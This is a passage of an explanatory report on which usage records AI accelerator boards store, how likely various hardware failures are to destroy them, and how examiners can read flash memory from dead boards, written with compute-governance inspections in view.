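# Recovering usage records from dead or damaged AI accelerator boards

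## What usage records does an accelerator board keep, and where?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's H100 and AMD's Instinct line. An accelerator board is the circuit board or module that holds the processor, its memory, its power circuits and a few small support chips. Several of these parts store data about the board's history. A usage record is any stored data that shows how long, how hard or for what purpose somebody used the accelerator.

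Outsiders have begun to care about these records because some AI rules depend on how much computing a company has done. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that regulators have no independent technical way to check the figure a developer reports. If an inspector asked for a board's records, the developer might say that the board had failed and the records were lost. This could be true, since accelerators do fail. How likely it is that the records were lost depends on which records existed and which memory held them.

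Nobody appears to have published a trial of recovering records from a dead AI accelerator, and most evidence about recovery comes from phones, vehicle recorders, aircraft electronics and storage drives. Manufacturers do describe what the boards store, in manuals and driver code, but only for working hardware and with some large gaps.

### The board, the server and their memory

In a data-center GPU, the AI chip shares a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model and its data during a job. Voltage regulators surround the package. Nearby, a flash chip holds the board's firmware and, on many boards, a small memory holds identity data and error lists. Some boards also carry a separate security chip. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* describes one, the CEC1712, which adds security features to those inside the GPU. NVIDIA ran short of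 the part and sold six products, including the A100 80GB, both with and without it. Two boards with the same model name can therefore carry different chips, and an examiner would have to use the part number to tell them apart.

A server typically holds four or eight of these boards. It also has ordinary processors (together called the host), storage drives, and a management controller, which is a small separate computer that monitors the hardware and keeps its own event log.

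High-bandwidth memory is volatile. It stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks away in a fraction of a second unless circuits refresh it. The working registers and counters inside the AI chip also need power to hold their data. A record kept only in these places disappears whenever the board loses power, including during an ordinary shutdown.

An accelerator server uses four kinds of nonvolatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. Flash memory stores a bit by trapping electrons in an insulated layer inside a transistor. The trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and a reading circuit detects the difference. In NOR flash, each cell has its own connection to the read line, so a controller can fetch any byte directly. NOR flash has a small capacity and wears slowly, and it usually holds firmware and settings. NAND flash,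 the kind used in phones and drives, connects its cells in series. This fits far more data in the same space, but a controller has to read a whole page at a time and correct the errors in it.

EEPROM traps charge in the same way as flash, but has extra circuitry that lets a controller rewrite a single byte. It is often a separate chip of a few hundred kilobytes or less. Fuse memory stores a bit by using a pulse of current to alter a microscopic link inside a chip. The change is permanent, so fuse memory suits keys and identity numbers.

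None of the four needs a working AI chip to retain its data. A GPU can burn out while the flash chip a few centimeters away keeps its contents.

### Inside the AI chip

The records an inspector most wants originate in the AI chip and mostly never leave it. The H100's performance counters track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over the links to other chips, according to Ansari, who draws on an analysis by the research organization RAND. Together, these come close to measuring computation directly. But engineers use the counters to debug and tune programs, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the user can control and reset them. NVIDIA's published list of data that persists on its boards does not include them.

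Fuse memory in the chip keeps its contents without power, but no public document shows a manufacturer using it to count usage. It is useful to an examiner for identifying the GPU. NVIDIA's management library, which administrators use to query GPUs, returns an identifier for each GPU that NVIDIA's *Device Queries* describes as globally unique and immutable. Fuses would be a suitable place to store this identifier, but the reference does not give its location.

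The chip may also keep records that the manuals don't cover. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)* mention "Isink lifetime updates" that one of the GPU's internal controllers sends to another, and a fix that reduced them from every 20 milliseconds to once an hour. The notes don't explain the term. It sounds like a running measure of electrical wear, which would be a kind of usage record, but that is a guess from the name.

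### Flash and EEPROM on the board

The board's flash holds the firmware that starts the GPU. Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* describes this firmware as a series of images laid end to end, which small controllers in the GPU read before any driver loads. NVIDIA boards also have a nonvolatile storage area called the InfoROM, which holds identity data, settings and error history. According to NVIDIA's *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo*, validation software reads the InfoROM "from the flash" and verifies its checksums, short codes used to detect accidental changes to stored data. The InfoROM also includes the board's part number and a version number for the InfoROM's contents.

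Most of the error history comes from error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware detect and often repair a flipped bit in memory. NVIDIA's ECC counts come in two sets, which last for very different lengths of time. NVIDIA's *Data Persistence* sorts the driver's data by how long it lasts. The table adds the running-time counter, which NVIDIA documents separately.

| Data | Where it is | How long it lasts |
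|---|---|---|
| Current ECC error counts | Driver state | Until the driver shuts the GPU down, typically after the last program exits |
| Per-process accounting data | Driver state | Until the driver unloads, in most cases at reboot |
| Aggregate ECC error counts, retired pages | InfoROM | The life of the board, unless somebody clears them |
| Seconds with the driver loaded | InfoROM, black-box object | Accumulates from one driver load to the next |

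The accounting data in the second row records how busy each program kept the GPU, how much memory it used, and how long it ran. It is the closest thing NVIDIA offers to a log of what a board did, but a routine reboot erases it, even on a healthy board. If an operator says this data is gone from a failed board, that is almost certainly true, and an inspector can usefully ask whether anyone saved a copy elsewhere.

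Retired pages are blocks of GPU memory that the driver has stopped using because they produced errors. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* (2019) describes them for GPUs older than the A100, such as the V100 and T4. The driver writes the count and address of each error to the InfoROM. It retires a 64-kilobyte page after one double-bit error, or after two single-bit errors at the same address. The InfoROM has room for 192 to 600 error addresses, depending on the model, and for 64 retired pages. Once the address list is full, the driver drops further addresses. Since driver version 410.72, the management library has also returned when each page was retired, so these older boards can hold dated evidence that they were running.

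From the A100 onward, NVIDIA GPUs replace faulty memory rows with spare ones. The basic query for these remapped rows returns two counts and two yes-or-no flags, but no dates.

An error count can be wrong, whether or not the board stores it. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article describes H100 servers that displayed an aggregate count of 18446744073709551615. That is 2^64 − 1, the largest number a 64-bit field can hold and the usual result when software subtracts 1 from zero in such a field. Dell attributes the number to a miscalculation and tells customers to update the driver.

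The part of the InfoROM that NVIDIA calls a black box, or BBX, contains the only stored figure that directly measures use. NVIDIA's *nvmlBBXTimeData_v1_t Struct Reference* (2026) defines it as the "cumulative number of seconds the GPU has had the driver loaded". The library also reports when the driver last wrote the black box to storage, so the stored copy can be out of date.

NVIDIA has published little else about the GPU's black box, but its driver code for the switch chips that connect GPUs inside a server also refers to a black box. The code declares functions that log link errors and ECC totals in the switch's InfoROM and add numbered exceptions, each with three words of data, to the switch's black box. The function that loads the black box takes the time and the operating system's type and version as inputs. A GPU's black box could well have similar entries, but the switch is a different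 chip, so this would need to be checked on a GPU.

AMD keeps its list of bad memory pages in an EEPROM that the driver can access over a two-wire bus. The Linux driver code from AMD (2019) defines the table's layout. Each 24-byte record uses one byte for the type of error, eight for a timestamp, and the rest for the memory bank, channel, address and retired page. The code assumes a 256-kilobyte chip, which has room for about 10,900 records. Once the table is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The code covers the Arcturus and Aldebaran chips of the MI100 and MI200 accelerators, among others.

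Some versions of the table also store a health percentage. With a limit of T bad pages and n found so far, the driver computes 100 × (T − n) / T, so a board with a limit of 50 and 10 bad pages scores 80. When n passes T, the driver can set the score to zero and change the tag at the head of the table from "AMDR" to "BADG". The table is a history of faults, like NVIDIA's list, and contains no running time or count of work done.

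An administrator can reset AMD's table through an interface listed in the Linux kernel documentation. On boards where the driver manages the EEPROM, the reset function writes a new header, plus a new health block if the table has one, and leaves the record area unchanged. Someone reading the EEPROM could probably still find the old entries by ignoring the header, until new entries overwrote them. On boards where firmware manages the EEPROM, the driver instead sends the firmware an erase command.

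### The rest of the server, and copies elsewhere

The management controller's log covers the hardware's physical condition. NVIDIA's public manual *Monitoring* describes such a log for the controller on BlueField-3, a network card. That controller records restarts, as well as temperatures, voltages and power readings that cross set limits. In one sample entry, a 12-volt supply has fallen to 6.048 volts, below the warning limit of 10.4. When the log is full, which is at 300 entries in the manual's example, new entries replace old ones. An administrator can also clear it with one command. GPU servers have controllers that do the same job, so their logs should hold the same type of content, but the capacity and the list of sensors will differ. Such a log could show that a server was on and running hot on a given day, but not which job it was running.

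Server makers publish "statements of volatility", inventories of every memory in a machine, for customers who have to wipe equipment before disposing of it. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a server built around four A100 GPUs, lists an 8-gigabyte NAND flash device for the management controller's firmware and tools. It also lists a small flash chip that holds the machine's service tag and a copy of the system event log. This chip is in the right-hand front panel, well away from the GPUs and the main board. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* also gives whether each memory holds user data and how to erase it.

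Dell's list doesn't cover the GPU boards because it leaves out optional components that are not soldered to the main board. Customers have to ask the component's maker about those. In the forum thread *P6000 letter of volatility*, a customer asks NVIDIA for this inventory for a workstation GPU. A reply in another thread, *Letter of Vloatility*, refers owners of two network cards to NVIDIA's support portal or a sales representative. NVIDIA has a document of this type for an embedded computer, the *Jetson Thor Series Modules Certificate of Volatility*. A public one for a current data-center GPU would answer much of this section's question, but none seems to exist.

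The richest records are on the host's drives, so they don't depend on the accelerator board surviving. NVIDIA's driver reports GPU faults to the host's system log under "Xid" numbers, such as 48 for an uncorrectable memory error, 63 for a retired page, and 64 for a page that failed to retire. Job schedulers record who ran which program on which GPUs. Monitoring software can store utilization and power readings every few seconds for months, and training programs save checkpoints of the model. Even a failed drive may stay on site. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020) lets owners of its DGX A100 servers keep defective drives because sensitive data may remain on them.

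Copies can also leave the site. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, accelerator types, power draw and network use for billing. Those records cover only each provider's own customers, so a company that runs its own machines would not appear in them. Electricity meters would capture that company's use, but only coarsely. In December 2025, NVIDIA added another possible source, a software service that lets data-center customers track their whole GPU fleet (Wccftech, *NVIDIA Will Now Let Data Center Customers Track Their Entire AI GPU*, 2025).

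### What a running-time counter could show about a hidden month

The black-box counter is the stored figure most likely to come up in a dispute. Suppose an operator declares that a board ran nonstop for one year (31,536,000 seconds) and then sat on a shelf for 30 days, but an inspector finds that the counter reads 34,128,000 seconds. The surplus is 2,592,000 seconds, or 30 days, which casts doubt on the operator's claim that the board was on a shelf, because no driver can load on a board without power.

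That works only because the declaration was exact. Suppose instead that the server was down for maintenance a tenth of the time, and the operator declared a full year anyway. The true total for the year would be about 328 days. A hidden month would bring it to 358, still within the declared 365, so the inspector would see nothing wrong. The counter holds a single total with no dates. Readings at the start and end of the month would reveal the hidden use, but only if someone had taken the first reading at the time.

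Even a clean surplus measures time, which is a poor guide to computation. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% of that rate, one board would do about 10^21 operations in 30 days, and ten thousand boards would reach 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Each board's counter would show the same 2,592,000 extra seconds whether the board spent the month on a frontier-scale training run or sat idle with the driver loaded.

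A retired page or an AMD error record dated inside the shelf month would show that the board had power that day. Memory errors are uncommon, so finding none would prove little. The management log might show heat or power warnings, which are more likely under heavy work than at idle. Only the host's files, or copies of them, would be likely to contain the program's name.

### What governance proposals would store

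Boards already keep the records described so far, which were designed for maintenance. AI governance researchers want boards to keep a count of computation that the owner cannot alter. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write that current commercial GPUs lack trustworthy usage monitoring, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging, which would reveal later changes to the log. They add that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device. They state this as background in their introduction and did not test it. It is consistent with the manuals, which describe resettable performance counters, a reset for AMD's error table and a clear command for the management log.

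O'Gara and colleagues describe the parts that a better record would need. Secure meters, which the user could not reset, would count arithmetic operations, memory traffic and data sent off the chip. A monotonic counter, which can only go up, would preserve the total through power cuts. Secure memory would store the values where only one trusted component could read or write them. The values might also be encrypted, which would make them harder for an examiner to recover if the chip holding the key failed. A protected clock would supply the dates that the black-box counter lacks.

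Fast-moving counts are hard to save because flash is slow to write and wears out. A cell in NOR flash typically tolerates around 100,000 rewrites, so it would last 28 hours if rewritten every second and about 11 years if rewritten every hour. O'Gara and colleagues suggest hourly saves as a compromise, with a capacitor that stores enough energy to write the final value when power fails. Without the capacitor, the chip could add a fixed amount to the total at each start, so that cutting the power never lowers it. For rare events, such as license activations, the chip could burn one fuse per event. A burned fuse can't be reset, but the supply of fuses is limited.

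Ansari compares three designs for metering on the chip. The first, from James Petrie, spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. The second puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything entering or leaving the AI chip. The third adapts the performance counters that GPUs already have. It would be the cheapest, but Ansari judges it the weakest against a hostile owner because firmware can access those counters.

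Ansari rates on-chip metering as a whole as still requiring research and development. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of work by leading chip companies, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Only the third design looks even possible for boards already in data centers.

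## Which kinds of accelerator failure leave the stored record readable?

To read the InfoROM on a working NVIDIA board, the driver on the host sends a request over PCIe, the standard link between a server's processors and its plug-in devices. A small controller inside the GPU then fetches the data from the flash chip. NVIDIA hasn't published this circuit, but *Xid Errors*, its list of fault codes, strongly hints at a flash chip. Codes 122, 123 and 124 stand for failed read, write and erase requests over SPI, the serial bus that usually connects a flash chip, and an erase request makes little sense for anything except flash.

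The record survives any failure that doesn't destroy the flash memory or its contents. Reading it with NVIDIA's software, however, requires a working host, link, power supply and GPU. If any of these fails, an examiner needs other equipment to read the record.

Operators of large clusters have published a lot about how often accelerators fail and why. They count errors, interruptions and sometimes replacements, but they don't report examining the flash on the boards they threw out. We therefore mostly have to infer from the circuit what each kind of failure does to the record, except where a reset brought the board back.

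### How many failures are permanent

Most GPU failures are temporary. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes recoverable failures, after which training can resume on the same hardware without a reset or repair, from fatal ones. It cites recoverable shares of 22.7% in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% on a cluster of 256 GPUs. The fatal class also includes GPUs that need only a reset, so it is too broad to show how often records are lost. An operator can blame a hardware failure for losing a board's records only if the board stays dead after a reset and a full power cycle, and that is much rarer.

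The best count comes from Delta, an academic supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 of its A100s over 895 days and 608 of its H100s over 146 days. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, and the staff replaced only four of them, all because they failed to boot. The H100s logged 1,821 errors, and the staff replaced two because of memory faults. Across both groups, the staff replaced about one GPU for every 2,800 errors. Nearly two-thirds of the errors were memory-access faults (Xid 31), which a bug in a user's program can cause. Excluding those, the staff replaced about one GPU for every 1,000 errors.

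By these figures, about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s needed replacing per year. There were so few replacements that the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Delta's GPUs may also be under less strain than those at a company training large models, since they were busy about half the time and ran at around 40 °C. The count also leaves out an early test period in which the staff replaced some hardware. The H100s were part of a combined processor module, the GH200, so their rate may not apply to ordinary H100 boards.

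Other operators report more trouble. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% per month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. Those rates cover hardware in general, so they can't be compared directly with Delta's GPU count. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 504 of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs over 55 days of a training campaign in South Korea. Lablup, which makes cluster management software, counted 17 failures. Five involved NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, two were memory errors, two were GPUs that dropped off the PCIe link, one was a firmware timeout, two were unreachable servers, and five were other problems such as slow performance. The operators also replaced a GPU that the host no longer recognized.

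The largest recent breakdown of interruptions by cause is from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions of a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The paper doesn't give the period, but its reported rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day implies about 74 days if each server had eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. High-bandwidth memory was the largest single cause, at 22.9%, followed by PCIe devices at 18.0%. Faulty GPU computation caused 7.4%.

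GPU computation used to be Meta's main cause of interruptions, and Salpekar and colleagues attribute its decline to fixes for specific faults and quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. GPU faults caused 30.1% of the 419 interruptions during 54 days of Meta's 2024 Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s, and memory faults caused 17.2%, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

These figures are all shares of interruptions, and an interruption does not necessarily mean a dead board. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted about 55,000 incidents from three months of training jobs. Only 76 were unavailable GPUs and 188 were GPU memory errors. Another 19,968 were "CUDA errors", a broad category named after NVIDIA's programming software. A CUDA error often isn't a hardware fault. When Wan and colleagues traced 62 illegal memory accesses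 in large jobs, 41 came from users' own code.

### Faults in the stacked memory

High-bandwidth memory is volatile, so it holds no lasting record. When some of its cells fail, the rest of the GPU normally keeps running and the driver can still write to the flash, so a memory fault tends to make the stored record longer.

When an A100 or H100 has an uncorrectable memory error, the driver ends the program that was using the bad address and takes that page of memory out of use. It also marks the faulty row for replacement with one of 512 spares at the next reset. Cui and colleagues found that these mechanisms limited the damage in 92% of uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's H100s. In the other 8%, the error could spread to other programs and the GPU needed a reset. Eight attempts to replace a row failed, and Cui and colleagues attribute this to a lack of spares. Throughout this process, the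 driver uses the flash only to save the list of faults.

In February 2019, Microway, a company that builds GPU servers, queried an older type of card that was still in use and had 15 retired pages. The card returned retirement dates from December 2017. NVIDIA accepts returns of such cards once they have 60 retired pages, out of a maximum of 64, so a card returned under this rule has an almost full list of retired pages. NVIDIA may also accept a card with 15 or more if the number is growing every week.

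The driver occasionally fails to record an entry. NVIDIA describes a timing flaw on these older GPUs when they run in persistence mode, which keeps the driver attached between jobs. If the machine is shut down right after a double-bit error, the driver may never add the affected page to the list. The system log then contains Xid 48, for the error, without the Xid 63 that should follow when the driver retires the page. On newer GPUs, Xid 140 covers uncorrectable errors that interrupt the driver before it can mark the bad memory. In both cases the new entry may be missing, but there is no reason to expect older entries to disappear.

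The GPU that the B200 operators replaced on November 17, 2025 had swapped out 254 memory rows that had correctable errors, slowly at first and then faster. It never logged an Xid. Then the host stopped recognizing it, and NVIDIA's software could no longer read anything from the board. Lablup could still publish the board's history because its monitoring system had collected readings every 30 seconds and stored them in a separate database. The board's flash probably also held the final count of replaced rows.

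### Faults in the AI chip and firmware hangs

A GPU that makes numerical errors can still respond to the driver, so its stored record can be read in the usual way. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model jumped by more than ten million.

If the chip doesn't start, the driver can't request data from the flash. The record is probably intact but unreachable. Delta's four dead A100s, which failed to boot, may have been in this condition. However, the GPU's startup firmware is also stored in flash, so a damaged flash chip could also have stopped them from booting. In that case, the InfoROM might be damaged as well. Cui and colleagues don't give a cause for the four failures, so it is unclear whether any of the records were lost.

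A message that no GPU is present doesn't prove that the chip is dead. In the NVIDIA forum thread *RTX Pro 6000 Workstation*, a user reports that NVIDIA's software found no devices, but the system log contained the card's unique identifier, its boot firmware version, and Xid 143, the code for a GPU that failed to initialize. The driver evidently exchanged some data with the card before startup failed. This was a workstation card, but it belongs to the same generation as the B200.

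Firmware hangs are far more common than dead chips. Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a processor called the GSP, which handles some of the driver's work. If it doesn't respond in time, the driver logs Xid 119. Delta's A100s logged 3,857 GSP errors, 26% of their total errors, while the H100s logged three. Nearly all of the A100 GSP errors either repeated or left the GPU unusable until staff reset it or rebooted the server. One recovery took 23 hours, including the time spent clearing other jobs off the server.

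At most four of those 3,857 errors can have ended in a dead board, since Delta's operators replaced only four A100s in total. In the rest, the GPU came back and its InfoROM could be read in the usual way. A hang therefore delays reading the record. It can also stop the driver from saving its latest figures, but it should not erase the earlier ones from flash.

### Lost links

Xid 79, "GPU has fallen off the bus", means the driver tried to reach the GPU over PCIe and couldn't. NVIDIA says the usual cause is a hardware failure on the PCIe link, though a failing GPU or a driver problem can also produce it. The loss is often temporary. Dell describes GPUs disappearing from its XE9680 servers with this code, often because of errors in the retimers, chips that clean up and resend the PCIe signal. The GPUs may reappear after someone disconnects and restores the server's power. The affected slots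 may also change from one occasion to the next, which suggests that the boards themselves are not at fault.

In a similar case on the B200 cluster, one server logged Xid 79 on October 20, 2025. It was training again by November 9, when it logged the same code, and was back in use later that month. The log identifies the server, not the individual board, so the staff could have swapped a GPU in between. On Delta, the A100s logged only ten of these errors in 895 days and the H100s logged none.

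While the link is down, the record is unreachable and the driver can't add to it, but the flash keeps what it already has. If the fault is in a retimer or a slot, moving the board to another server should make the record readable with NVIDIA's own software. If the GPU itself has failed, moving the board won't make the record readable that way. An Xid 79 doesn't show which of these faults occurred. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* tells operators to keep the complete message and the surrounding log entries, because some diagnoses depend on a combination of codes. If an operator says that a board is dead and offers only an Xid 79, that evidence shows only that the board was unreachable at one moment.

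NVLink faults matter even less to the record, because the driver reads the InfoROM over PCIe. Delta's A100s logged 1,922 NVLink errors, 13% of their total. The staff considered most of these harmless, and only two incidents needed a reset. NVLink errors can also help date a failure. When a GPU fails, the GPUs linked to it may log Xid 74 because the link has gone down, so the host's log can contain the time of the failure even if the failed GPU never reported an error.

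### Power, solder and coolant

The remaining physical failures are the most likely to permanently disable a board, and the public data on them is poor. Meta's list has no category for power-circuit failures in GPUs. Such failures could be among the 50 cases of faulty GPU computation or the seven unexplained cases.

An accelerator board takes in 12 volts, or around 48 volts on many server modules, and its regulators convert this to about one volt for the AI chip. If a regulator simply stops, the chip gets no power and the board looks dead. The flash usually has its own 1.8 or 3.3 volt supply, and the record should be intact even if that fails too. The mildest power fault is a missing cable, which the driver logs as Xid 54. NVIDIA's command-line tool can report the unplugged cable, so at least some of the board must still be responding.

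A short circuit is more dangerous. If a transistor in the main regulator fails as a short, the full input voltage can reach the AI chip and destroy it. The flash has a separate supply, but its regulator could fail in the same way, and a 3.3-volt flash chip typically tolerates little more than 4 volts. Current could also flow from the ruined AI chip into the flash through the wires connecting them. Either could burn out the circuits needed to read the memory cells, even if the cells still held their charge. Among failures without an external cause, this is probably the most likely to destroy the record, but nobody has published how often it does.

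Cracked solder is less damaging. An accelerator heats up and cools down as jobs start and stop, and the chip, its package and the board expand by different amounts. Over many cycles, the joints between them can crack. A crack under the AI chip can cut off its power, its memory or its PCIe link, so the symptoms vary. Cui and colleagues say that a loose connection, or a contact worn out by repeated heating and cooling, often causes Xid 79. Some of the ten cases on Delta may therefore have been connector faults.

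The flash is a small separate chip with only a few contacts, and it produces little heat, so its joints should be under less strain. A crack in one of them would not affect the data inside the chip. A board with a cracked joint may also work intermittently, and an examiner who gets it to start even once may be able to copy the InfoROM with ordinary software.

Many accelerator servers now use liquid cooling. If the coolant only stops flowing, the GPU overheats, but it should slow down or shut off long before the flash is in danger. A leak is worse, because the liquid can short-circuit a running board and later corrode its contacts. Liquid doesn't remove the charge that stores data in flash cells, so the record is at risk mainly if a short puts too much voltage through the flash, or if somebody turns the power back on before cleaning the board. A leak can also reach several boards and the management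 controller at once, which puts some copies of the record at risk.

Leaks appear to be rare. Meta's job had two interruptions from system cooling, 0.3% of the total, but the list doesn't show whether either was a leak. Delta's A100s and H100s are all liquid-cooled, and Cui and colleagues don't mention leaks among the reasons for replacing GPUs.

### Damage to the InfoROM itself

A fault in the InfoROM would most directly support a claim of loss. NVIDIA's software has a warning for this, "infoROM is corrupted", but it covers a range of problems, some of which are not damage.

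Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* explains that the warning appears when the InfoROM fails a health check and the driver treats its content as unreliable. The stored error history may be affected, and the GPU may resume using memory pages that it should have retired. The driver ignores some of the content, but this doesn't erase it. A single wrong bit can make a checksum fail, so an examiner who copied the whole flash might find most of the record intact.

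The warning can appear when nothing is wrong with the flash. A Supermicro customer saw it on all four GTX 1080 cards in one server, and Supermicro told the customer to install a newer driver. Four flash chips are unlikely to fail together, so a software fault is a much better explanation. This is one case involving an old consumer card, but it shows that the warning alone doesn't prove a record was lost.

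Xid 125, one of two Xid codes that also concern the InfoROM, indicates a failure of its file system, which tracks where each item is stored. As on a computer's drive, damage to the file system can prevent software from finding data that is still there. NVIDIA lists the code without explaining it or saying how often it occurs.

Xid 93 means that the driver couldn't update the InfoROM because it had reached a wear limit. The old data remains readable, but no new data is added. Somebody has to set this limit with NVIDIA's NVFlash tool, and NVIDIA says Xid 93 usually means the feature was used deliberately. If the limit also applies to the black-box object, as the description suggests, an operator could use it to stop the running-time counter while the board kept working. The host's log should then contain Xid 93, unless somebody deleted it.

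Of the failures covered here, only failure of the flash chip itself probably destroys the record, and even then a laboratory might recover part of it. The closest thing to a field count is the 77 SPI read and write failures that Delta's A100s logged in 895 days. Cui and colleagues treat these as a breakdown in communication with the controller that manages the GPU's power and clock speeds. The names of the codes suggest instead that they were failed attempts to reach the flash. If so, most must have been temporary, since Delta replaced only four A100s. That fits the advice in NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage*, which is to report a failed write and reset the GPU.

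### Expected state of the record after each failure

The shares in this table come from field data. The last column shows whether the expected state of the record is based on "data", meaning that boards of some type demonstrably came back or returned their records, or on "reasoning", meaning an inference from the circuit.

| Failure | Share of cases, where known | Expected state of the record | Basis for the state |
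|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked-memory fault | 22.9% of interruptions at Meta | Readable with normal software, often with new entries | Data from an older card; reasoning for newer ones |
| AI chip runs but computes wrongly | 7.4% of interruptions at Meta for faulty computation, 5.5% for numerical errors | Readable with normal software | Reasoning |
| AI chip does not start | 4 of 448 A100s replaced in 895 days on Delta | Intact but unreachable, unless bad flash caused the failure | Reasoning |
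| Firmware hang (Xid 119) | 26% of A100 errors on Delta; 1 of 17 failures on the B200 cluster | Readable after a reset or reboot | Data that GPUs recover; reasoning for the record |
| Lost PCIe link (Xid 79) | 0.07% of A100 errors on Delta; 2 of 17 failures on the B200 cluster | Intact but unreachable; often readable after a power cycle or in another server | Data that GPUs can return; reasoning for the record |
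| NVLink fault | 13% of A100 errors on Delta; 5 of 17 failures on the B200 cluster | Readable with normal software | Reasoning |
| Power circuit stops | Unknown | Intact but unreachable | Reasoning |
| Power circuit shorts | Unknown | Usually intact but unreachable; gone if the surge reaches the flash | Reasoning |
| Cracked solder or bad connector | Unknown; some cases appear as Xid 79 | Intact; unreachable or readable intermittently | Reasoning |
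| Coolant leak | Unknown; all system cooling faults were 0.3% of interruptions at Meta | Probably intact if the power stayed off afterward; otherwise uncertain | Reasoning |
| InfoROM warning or file-system failure | Unknown | Wholly or partly intact, though normal software may reject it | Data for one false alarm; otherwise reasoning |
| InfoROM wear limit reached (Xid 93) | Unknown | Old entries readable, new ones missing | NVIDIA's description of the code |
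| Flash chip fails | Unknown | Gone, or recoverable only in part | Reasoning |

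## How do examiners read memory on a board that no longer works?

When an accelerator's AI chip or power circuit fails, the usage record usually stays in the flash, but NVIDIA's software can no longer reach it. Examiners of damaged phones face the same problem, since a phone that won't start may still have a working memory chip. They have several ways to read the chip and try the gentlest first, because some of the others permanently change the board.

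| Method, from least to most destructive | What must still work | Is a second attempt possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Query the management controller | Standby power, the controller, and its wiring to the board | Yes, though each restart can add log entries |
| Read the memory in circuit | The memory chip, and a supply line with no short | Yes |
| Repair the board | The memory chip, the AI chip and most of the board | Usually, but a revived board may write new data |
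| Move the memory to a donor board | The memory chip, plus a matching board that works | A few times, until heat or handling ruins the contacts |
| Remove the memory and read it (chip-off) | The memory chip | Reading can be repeated; removal can't |
| Reconnect the silicon inside the memory package | The silicon itself | Rarely |

Nearly all published trials of these methods used phones or USB drives. How well the results apply to an accelerator depends mainly on which kind of memory chip holds the record and how hard that chip is to access.

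### Querying the management controller

A server's management controller runs on standby power, so it can keep working while the accelerators are dead and the host is off. Without opening the server, an examiner can connect to the controller's network port, log in, and copy the event log, the sensor readings and the list of installed parts.

The controller may also be able to identify a dead accelerator. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues on behalf of NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, sets out a common design for this. Every plug-in accelerator card must have a small EEPROM that holds its manufacturer, product name, part number and serial number. The controller reads this chip over a two-wire bus that is separate from PCIe, so it could still identify a card whose PCIe link had failed. A larger board with several accelerators must have its own management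 controller, which reports temperatures, power and faults over the network.

The design doesn't require the EEPROM to hold any usage data, and it lists debug logs and full diagnostic dumps only as future additions. The specification is also an early version, 0.5, so a particular server may not follow it.

The main risk at this stage is losing old log entries. Every restart adds events to a log of limited size, so the examiner should copy the log before anyone tries to restart the server.

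The controller's data can also show that the accelerator isn't the broken part. 최 (2026), in *고장 난 GPU, AI가 먼저 원인 찾는다⋯구글, 서버 수리시간 18% 단축*, describes HardwareDx, a Google system that uses AI to find the faulty component in servers with more than 100 replaceable parts. If two GPUs that share a PCIe switch disappear together, the system treats the switch as the more likely cause. If the switch is at fault, an examiner could read both GPUs' records in another server. Google found that HardwareDx cut the average repair time by 18.3% compared with its older diagnostic rules, based on 225 repairs of H100 machines. An operator with a system like this should have a file showing which part failed, and an inspector could ask for it.

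### Reading the memory in circuit

To read a small flash chip on a dead board, the examiner identifies the chip from its markings, looks up its voltage and pin layout, and attaches a clip or thin wires to its contacts. A chip reader supplies power and sends a read command with a starting address. The chip then returns its contents one bit per clock tick. At ten million ticks a second, a 16-megabyte chip takes about 13 seconds to read.

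Hobbyists use this technique on graphics cards with corrupted firmware. The clip and reader cost a few dollars. Some flash chips have flat contacts under their edges that a clip can't grip, so the examiner has to use fine probes or solder wires to them. The AI chip doesn't need to work, but it can interfere with the read because it is still connected to the flash.

Janushkevich (2025), in *Extracting Embedded MultiMediaCard (eMMC) contents in-system*, explains how to read eMMC, a package that combines NAND flash with a small controller. An eMMC chip has about 150 contacts, but Janushkevich uses only a clock line, a command line, one data line and power. The signal lines often have small resistors next to the chip, which are good places to attach wires. To identify each line, Janushkevich starts the device and records the digital signals on the candidate lines with a logic analyzer.

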